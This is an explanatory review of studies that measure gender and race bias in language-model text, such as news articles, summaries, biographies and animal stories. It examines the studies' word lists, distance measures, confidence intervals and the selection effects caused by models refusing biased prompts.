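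Steen and Markert tested seven summarizers, including three sizes of Llama 2. The word shares in the summaries differed from those in the balanced articles by 0.00 to 0.07. The odds that a summary mentioned a given person differed between men and women by at most 4%. Steen and Markert concluded that gender had no significant effect on which people the summaries included.

The confidence intervals allow for somewhat larger effects. For BART trained on BBC summaries, the estimated difference in odds was 2%, but the interval ran from 0% to 11%, so this experiment can't rule out an effect of 10%, which would matter to women in the news. For Llama 2 13B, the interval ran from 2% to 6%, so there may be a small effect.

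These intervals come from a bootstrap over the 683 original stories. Steen and Markert also resampled the 20 versions of each story, which usually gave narrower intervals because it left out the variation between stories. The experiment has 13,660 inputs, but for most purposes its sample size is 683.

To check that the method could find a planted bias, they also told Llama 2 13B to focus on the women in the text. The distance in word shares rose from 0.07 to 0.42. This shows that the method can detect a blatant preference, but not that it would detect a subtle one.

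The models did show a strong bias toward men when they added people who were not in the articles. Among the added people whose gender Steen and Markert could identify, between 81% and 94% were male, depending on the model. Many were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, whose names apparently came from the training data. Some models also credited articles to real contributors to CNN or the BBC, most of them male. One model's interval was very wide, from 64% to 100% male, because that model added few people.

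### Asking for a biased journalist

Fang and colleagues changed the prompt in their news study to see whether a malicious user could make the bias worse. They asked each model to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, or male superiority. ChatGPT refused 89.13% of these requests, and no other model refused any.

Among the articles that ChatGPT did write, the percentage showing "female prejudice" (a lower female share than the newspaper's) rose from 56.63% of 2,045 articles to 63.59% of 412. Regression to the mean inflates both percentages. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 12 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

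But the 412 headlines are the ones for which ChatGPT agreed to write an article, and it may have agreed more readily for some subjects than for others, so they are not a random selection from the 2,045. Suppose the prejudice percentage is 50% for business headlines and 70% for sports headlines, whatever the prompt. If a third of the ordinary articles are about sport, the overall percentage is 56.7%. If two thirds of the articles left after refusals are about sport, it is 63.3%. The prompt would then seem to have raised the prejudice by almost 7 points, even though the percentage for each subject stayed the same.

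If all 412 headlines are among the 2,045 and the biased prompt had no effect on the articles, then to account for the increase, ChatGPT would have had to accept 23% of the headlines whose ordinary article showed "prejudice" and 17% of the others. That difference isn't large, so selection could plausibly explain the whole increase.

This explanation is less convincing for the topic-based result. For it to account for the rise from 25.86% to 59.97%, ChatGPT would have had to accept the "prejudiced" headlines more than four times as often as the others. The prompt probably changed what ChatGPT wrote about, but it is harder to tell by how much. Fang and colleagues used each model's own sentences to decide which topics were female, and a prompt about male superiority could change that classification too.

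The LLaMA-7B result shows how easy it is to read too much into the word-level change. The model refused nothing, yet its prejudice percentage fell by 7.4 points when the prompt asked for a sexist journalist. The instruction is unlikely to have made it fairer. The number of scored pairs also rose by half, so the two percentages describe different sets of headlines.

Fang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT produces more biased content than the other models when it does not refuse a biased prompt. This is true when bias is measured by topic. ChatGPT's word share also changed the most in the expected direction, but at 63.59% it was still below Grover's 71.30% and GPT-2's 70.48% under the same kind of prompt.

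A cleaner comparison would use only the headlines for which ChatGPT answered both prompts and compare the two articles for each. This would measure the effect of changing the prompt on the requests ChatGPT accepts, but not the outcome for all users who make such requests, since nine out of ten get no article. The refusal rate should therefore be reported next to the score. Combining the two into one number would require deciding how harmful a refusal is.

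### Changing what a model learns from

Prompts can reveal a bias but not its source, which researchers can investigate by changing the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents about stereotyped professions. The resulting models had a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. Because the rest of each document stayed the same, this result is fairly direct evidence that the pronouns in training data contribute to the bias.

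In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied what happens when a model learns from text that a model wrote, which may happen more often now that the web contains so much of it. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used for the next round of training, for five rounds in all.

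To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions for each of about 19,600 real biographies it had not seen. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. They then combined these differences into a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. The table gives this root mean square in percentage points.

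| Training text | After the first human-written round | Highest later value | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Same model throughout, completing real openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model throughout, imitating three examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Fresh model each round, completing real openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh model each round, imitating three examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

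Training repeatedly on the human-written text left the gap almost unchanged, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. Some individual changes were large. After five rounds in the second row, the model correctly chose "nurse" over "physician" 43 points less often for male nurses than for female ones, compared with 9 points at the start.

Proskurina and colleagues say that bias rises before the model's general ability collapses. The early rounds support this claim, because the gap grew in all four settings after one round while scores on a general knowledge test barely moved. The third row is less clear, because its gap had almost returned to the starting value by the end, when the model's test score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve. The tables have no confidence intervals, and the experiment used one small model and one kind of text. The results are good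 evidence that bias can rise before ability collapses, but weak evidence about how much this affects the largest models.

### Distances between embeddings

Proskurina and colleagues used a Wasserstein distance in this experiment too, though not to measure bias. They turned each text into an embedding and compared the set of embeddings for generated biographies with the set for human-written ones. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings and $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of weight moved from one to the other, they minimised

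$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\|x_i - y_j\|^2 + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(\log \pi_{ij} - 1)$$

and took the square root. The first part is an ordinary transport cost, with the squared distance between two embeddings as the ground cost. The second part is the *regularization*. It favours plans that spread each text's weight over several partners, which makes the calculation much faster. The drawback is that two identical collections no longer get a distance of exactly zero.

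A distance between article embeddings can detect differences that word shares miss. For example, half the group words in each of two collections of news articles could be female, but the women could be scientists and ministers in one collection and the wives and mothers of the men in the other. The word shares would be identical, but the embeddings would probably differ. The distance also covers articles with no group words.

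However, nobody can say what a given value means. Unlike a total variation distance, an embedding distance can't be read as percentage points, and a different embedding program would give a different number. The distance also reflects all differences between the texts at once, including subject, style and nonsense. Proskurina and colleagues found larger distances when they made the model's word choices more random, although randomness has no obvious connection with gender. And if the embedding program has learned to associate nurses with women, the measurement will include that stereotype.

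A small embedding distance does not guarantee low bias. The researchers chose their settings partly because the generated biographies were close to the human-written ones, but the gap between men and women still grew when they trained the model on the generated biographies.

To make embeddings easier to interpret, Steen and Markert removed names and gendered pronouns from the summaries of all-male and all-female stories, then used the similarity of the embeddings to guess which version a summary came from. The guesses were right 62% of the time for BART trained on BBC summaries but only 52% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for random guessing. They then read the summaries that were easiest to tell apart and found that BART had described women as the "first woman" or "first female" in a position 23 times, and men as the "first man" only once. A word count would have recorded those phrases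 as extra mentions of women.

### Who chooses the people?

Fang and colleagues found gender distances of 0.15 to 0.32 in matched articles, while Steen and Markert found 0.07 or less in summaries. Part of this gap comes from the calculation, since the first study averaged distances within pairs and the second pooled the counts. Writing from a headline also gives a model much more freedom than summarizing a full article, because a headline may not say who is in the story and the model then has to invent or recall people, whereas the article already includes them.

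The two studies agree better on the people the models added. The summarizers treated the men and women in an article almost equally, but the people they invented were overwhelmingly male. This fits the skew toward male pronouns that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found in most models they tested, and suggests that a matched comparison partly measures which people a model writes about when the prompt doesn't specify them.

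The studies' findings on race differ but don't directly contradict each other, because the studies tested different models. All seven models in Fang and colleagues' study had a lower Black share than the newspapers. When Steen and Markert gave people in the articles stereotypically Black or white names, most summarizers treated the two groups alike, but BART trained on BBC summaries was more likely to mention the people with Black names, with odds about 17% higher. A model could also introduce fewer Black people itself and still be fair to those already in the text.

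A researcher could test this by taking real headlines that name one person, making a male, a female and a reworded version of each, and generating several full articles per version. The named person's pronouns will change with the name, so the word shares should leave out words that refer to that person. If the experts and witnesses in the story also change gender more than they do after a simple rewording, the model is reacting to the name.

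## Whether word shares capture the bias people care about

Fang and colleagues' gender scores all depend on the same 40 words. An article can belittle women without changing the balance of those words, and a change in the balance doesn't necessarily mean that the article treats anyone unfairly.

### What the gender list counts

For each gender, the list has four pronouns and 16 other words, such as "daughter", "women" and "nephew". It leaves out "wife", "husband", "grandmother", "spokeswoman", "chairman", "Mr.", "Ms." and all first names. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses a much longer list, which includes "congresswoman", "widow" and "waitress".

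The female share of gendered words can differ from the female share of people mentioned. An example sentence from Fang and colleagues describes a book that examines "the novelist himself" and reveals "his harsh treatment of some of the women in his life". The sentence has three male words and one female word, so its female share is 25%, but the male words all refer to one man, while "women" refers to at least two people. Counting every pronoun helps measure prominence, since a person mentioned repeatedly is more prominent, but the prominent person here is the one who behaved badly. The sentence-level analysis labels the sentence male, so any negative sentiment in it counts as sentiment about men.

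A few words can make a large difference in a short article. Here is another invented one:

> Ms. Alvarez, the widow of a former mayor, said on Monday that she would run for his old seat. A spokeswoman said the campaign would open two offices. The late mayor's brother, a retired judge, said he would not endorse anyone. Two councilwomen have already backed Ms. Alvarez.

| What counts | Female | Male | Female share |
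|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' list | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Pronouns only | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Their list plus "Ms." and "Mr." | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Their list plus "widow", "spokeswoman" and "councilwomen" | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Their list plus all of these | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| People instead of words | 4 | 2 | 67% |

A poor list matters mainly when it distorts the generated article and the newspaper's article differently, as it can when their writing habits differ. Suppose a model writes the same four sentences, except that the last one ends "have already backed her". Fang and colleagues' list gives the model a female share of 2/5 and the newspaper a share of 1/4, a distance of 0.15. If titles counted, both shares would be 1/2 and the distance would be zero. The New York Times normally uses "Mr." and "Ms." in its news pages, so a model that prefers pronouns could differ from it in this way.

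The list also covers only two genders. "They" isn't on it, so an article about a nonbinary person either has no group words or gets its share entirely from words about other people.

### What the race rules count

The race rules count "white", "black" or "Asian" only before an occupation or gender word, so they miss phrases that are common in news stories about race. "Black voters" and "Black residents" don't count, because "voters" and "residents" are neither occupation nor gender words. "Asian American woman" doesn't count either, because "American" comes between "Asian" and "woman".

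Fang and colleagues chose White, Black and Asian because these groups made up 80% of the US population in the 2020 census. The census records Hispanic origin in a separate question, and about 19% of Americans reported it that year. The method has no category for Hispanic people or Native Americans, so a Latina senator, for example, counts as White, Black or Asian, or isn't counted.

Most of the difficulty probably comes from the names the researchers classified by hand. Many Wikipedia pages don't state a person's race, so whoever classifies the name has to infer it from a photograph or family history. Some people also belong to more than one group. Kamala Harris, the US vice president when the articles appeared, has a Jamaican father and an Indian mother. If a newspaper article names only Harris and the generated article names only a Black senator, the distance is 0 if Harris counts as Black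 and 1 if she counts as Asian. The main text doesn't report how many people classified each name or how often they agreed.

### How much results depend on the list

Antoniak and Mimno (2021) argued that the word lists used to measure bias can themselves be biased and need checking before use. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) set out to reproduce that paper in *[Re] Badder Seeds*.

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) shows that the choice of word list can change a conclusion about bias. It measured whether word embeddings placed positive words closer to some groups than to others, first with one large list of positive and negative words and then with 16 more. One trend appeared only with the additional lists, and a popular list of 50 words sometimes gave misleading results. These lists contained positive and negative words rather than words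 for groups, so the study is only indirect evidence about word shares.

A longer word list isn't always better. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) criticises existing lists as often too short and partly made up of questionable words, but notes that rare words have little effect on measurements. For news, adding "wife" and "Ms." would probably affect the measurement far more than adding "abbess" and "czarina", both on the longer list mentioned above.

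The simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis with different word lists. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) does this with one list of only pronouns and role words, such as family terms, and another of only first names. For matched news articles, a ranking of models that stayed the same with both lists would be more convincing than one based on a single list. Others could try this on Fang and colleagues' published data.

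### More women, described differently

Even a perfect word list would count only who appears in a text. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) studied both who appears and how models describe them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b for biographies and personas (short character sketches) of people in 63 occupations, without specifying a gender. They generated 100 texts per occupation for each of two prompts, and inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles.

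On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than US labour statistics suggest. This was true even in many occupations where most workers are men, though not in manual ones such as plumber and carpenter. Someone who looked only at the female share might conclude that the old bias against women had disappeared or even reversed.

The descriptions of women and men still differed. For occupations in which each gender made up at least 10% of the texts, the researchers generated more texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each prompt. They then identified the words that were significantly more common for one gender. In GPT-4o-mini's texts about software engineers, these included "diversity", "advocate" and "empathetic" for women, and "gaming", "architecture" and "startup" for men.

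To see whether these differences matched the models' ideas of women and men, Mickel and colleagues also requested texts about a woman or a man explicitly. Let $S$ be the distinctive words for one gender when the prompt didn't mention gender, and let $F$ and $M$ be the distinctive words when it asked for a woman or a man. Their score is

$$\Delta(S) = CH(S,F) - CH(S,M), \qquad CH(S,T) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\min_{t \in T} d(s,t),$$

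where $d$ is the distance between two words' embeddings. In other words, each word in $S$ is paired with its nearest neighbour in the other set, and the distances are averaged. A negative score means that the words are closer to those for an explicitly requested woman. The scores for women and men differed in all three models, with p-values below $10^{-15}$. The gap was larger for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5, although the evidence for that change is much weaker (p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04).

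The researchers also sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning and found that 1,346 of them, or 90%, were at least 50% more common for one gender. A high percentage was to be expected, because they had selected the words for differing by gender. The content of the clusters is more informative. Those about empathy, yoga, inspiration and advocacy leaned female, and one about sports leaned male.

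A word share doesn't measure any of this, because it depends only on the words on its list. "She inspires her team" and "She debugs her code" each have two female words and no male ones, so both have a female share of 100%. A sentiment score might miss the difference too, because "inspiring" and "passionate" are compliments. Mickel and colleagues argue that such praise can still do harm, for example by implying that women succeed through exceptional personal effort and that promoting diversity is their job.

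A developer could raise the female share, and so improve the score against an equal split, by adding more stereotyped portrayals of women.

### Animals called "it"

A share that leaves out neutral texts can hide missing female characters, as the animal stories in *Neutrality Bites* showed. For that study, Finkley, Li and Walsh had the models continue a line in which an animal says "I must go to the" farm, kitchen, river or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt didn't indicate its gender.

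Only 513 of the main characters were female, and more than half of these were cats. Mistral Medium wrote nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all cats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to write female characters for all seven animals. Characters without a gender were almost always referred to as "it" or only by the animal's name, such as "the pig", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

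A researcher can treat neutral characters as a third group instead of dropping neutral stories. The table compares the two choices, using total variation distances calculated from the study's percentages. The reference is the 1,327 stories that people completed in the survey.

| Model | Distance without neutral stories | Distance with neutral as a third group |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
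| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.24 | 0.25 |

OLMo3 goes from first place to last because it leaves so many animals neutral. GPT-4o has the lowest score in the last column because it writes male animals about as often as people do. Its remaining distance comes almost entirely from writing neutral animals where people wrote female ones. A model can therefore have a low three-group distance even if it loses most female characters, so the signed differences are needed here as well.

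(The survey used only the river setting, where the models were somewhat more neutral than elsewhere, so these distances are approximate.)

Whether neutrality is a fault depends on the text. A news report that calls someone "the minister" throughout may be well edited. Finkley and colleagues object to the combination of many neutral characters, many male characters and almost no female ones. They recommend measures that include neutral characters without treating neutrality as the ideal.

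### Do results carry over to other kinds of text?

A model that does well in one setting may do badly in another. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested this for stereotypes about occupations in *Bias in Language Models*. Their standard test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male or female. They then had models write bedtime stories, personas of product users and short texts for people learning English, all about the same 40 occupations.

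They calculated three measures for both kinds of test. *Neutrality* is the average absolute difference between the male and female probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance from an equal split. *Skew* is the average signed difference, which shows whether a model favours men or women overall. *Stereotype* measures how much more often the model follows each occupation's majority gender than goes against it.

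Models' rankings on the standard test barely predicted their rankings on the longer texts. Across the three measures and three kinds of text, the rank correlations ran from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on the corresponding measure for longer texts. Rankings on one kind of longer text didn't predict rankings on another well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

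These correlations are imprecise because only seven models have standard test results. With seven models and no true relationship, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.41, so even 0.57 could be chance, and the study could easily miss a moderate true correlation. Chance also affects the neutrality scores. A model that picked genders by coin toss would average about 0.15 with 30 texts per occupation, or 0.10 with the 64 that some models wrote. The study therefore gives developers no reason to substitute one test for another, though it doesn't prove that the tests are unrelated.

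The result is a reason to be careful with scores from a single kind of text. A model with a low distance for news may still make most of the doctors in its bedtime stories male. The result isn't a reason to reject word counts, since Lum and colleagues used pronouns to classify the longer texts.

Readers also need to know which people a result covers. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent or serve demographic groups. Only 22% included any gender beyond male and female, and 36% didn't say which population their findings applied to. Of the papers that concluded models were representative, 35% didn't specify which genders they had studied and 47% didn't specify which races.

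Papers that named no population were also the most likely to find models representative, at 45%, compared with 22% of those that explicitly studied the United States. Vague reporting may not be the cause, because many of the papers without a named population tested ways to reduce bias, and the reviewers counted a successful method as a positive conclusion. Fang and colleagues document their work well by these standards. They name their categories and print the full gender list, so a critic can see which groups and words are missing.

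### The case for counting anyway

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) calls matching words against a list "interpretable and technically simple", and this is a real advantage. Anyone can check a gender score with a pencil. The count costs almost nothing for a million articles, and it will give the same result next year, whereas a commercial model that judges bias may change without notice. (The race score is less reproducible, because it depends on people's judgements about names.)

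Word shares are also better at detecting changes than at measuring levels. Suppose a list catches 60% of the words for women and 80% of those for men. If the true female share is 50%, the measured share is 43%. If the true share rises to 60%, the measured share rises to 53%. Both measurements are 7 points too low, but the measured change of 10 points is correct. A developer could run the same headlines through each new version of a model and investigate any sudden shift. This method fails if the new version changes its wording, for instance by replacing "she" with "the minister", so the developer should also track how many articles have no group words.

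### Checks against human judgement

Several studies have checked whether word counts identify gender correctly, and the results depend on the text. Mickel and colleagues' method was right more than 99.6% of the time on texts whose prompts had specified the gender, because each text was about one person. Finkley and colleagues needed software to work out which character a pronoun refers to. Measured against their own labels for 200 stories, the software had an average F1 score of 0.95 (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1).

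*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) decided against using pronouns to identify gender in its stories, which averaged almost 1,400 words. When a story had several characters, it was hard to tell whom "he" or "she" meant, and first-person stories might not use either pronoun for the main character. The researchers used characters' names instead and labelled 3,000 stories by hand. News articles are more like these stories than like biographies because they usually mention several people.

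None of these checks shows that readers would find an article with a larger distance more biased. Fang and colleagues do not compare their word-level scores with human ratings in the main text. Such ratings would be noisy. *MABPD* (2026), which describes a system for detecting bias in political news, notes that even trained experts often disagree about which words are biased.

In a direct test, several readers would compare the same pairs of generated and newspaper articles, without being told which is which, and judge whether either article treats women or men less fairly. Researchers could then check whether the ratings correlate with the distance, the signed difference or neither. The signed difference seems more likely to correlate with ratings of unfairness to women, because it keeps the direction of the gap.
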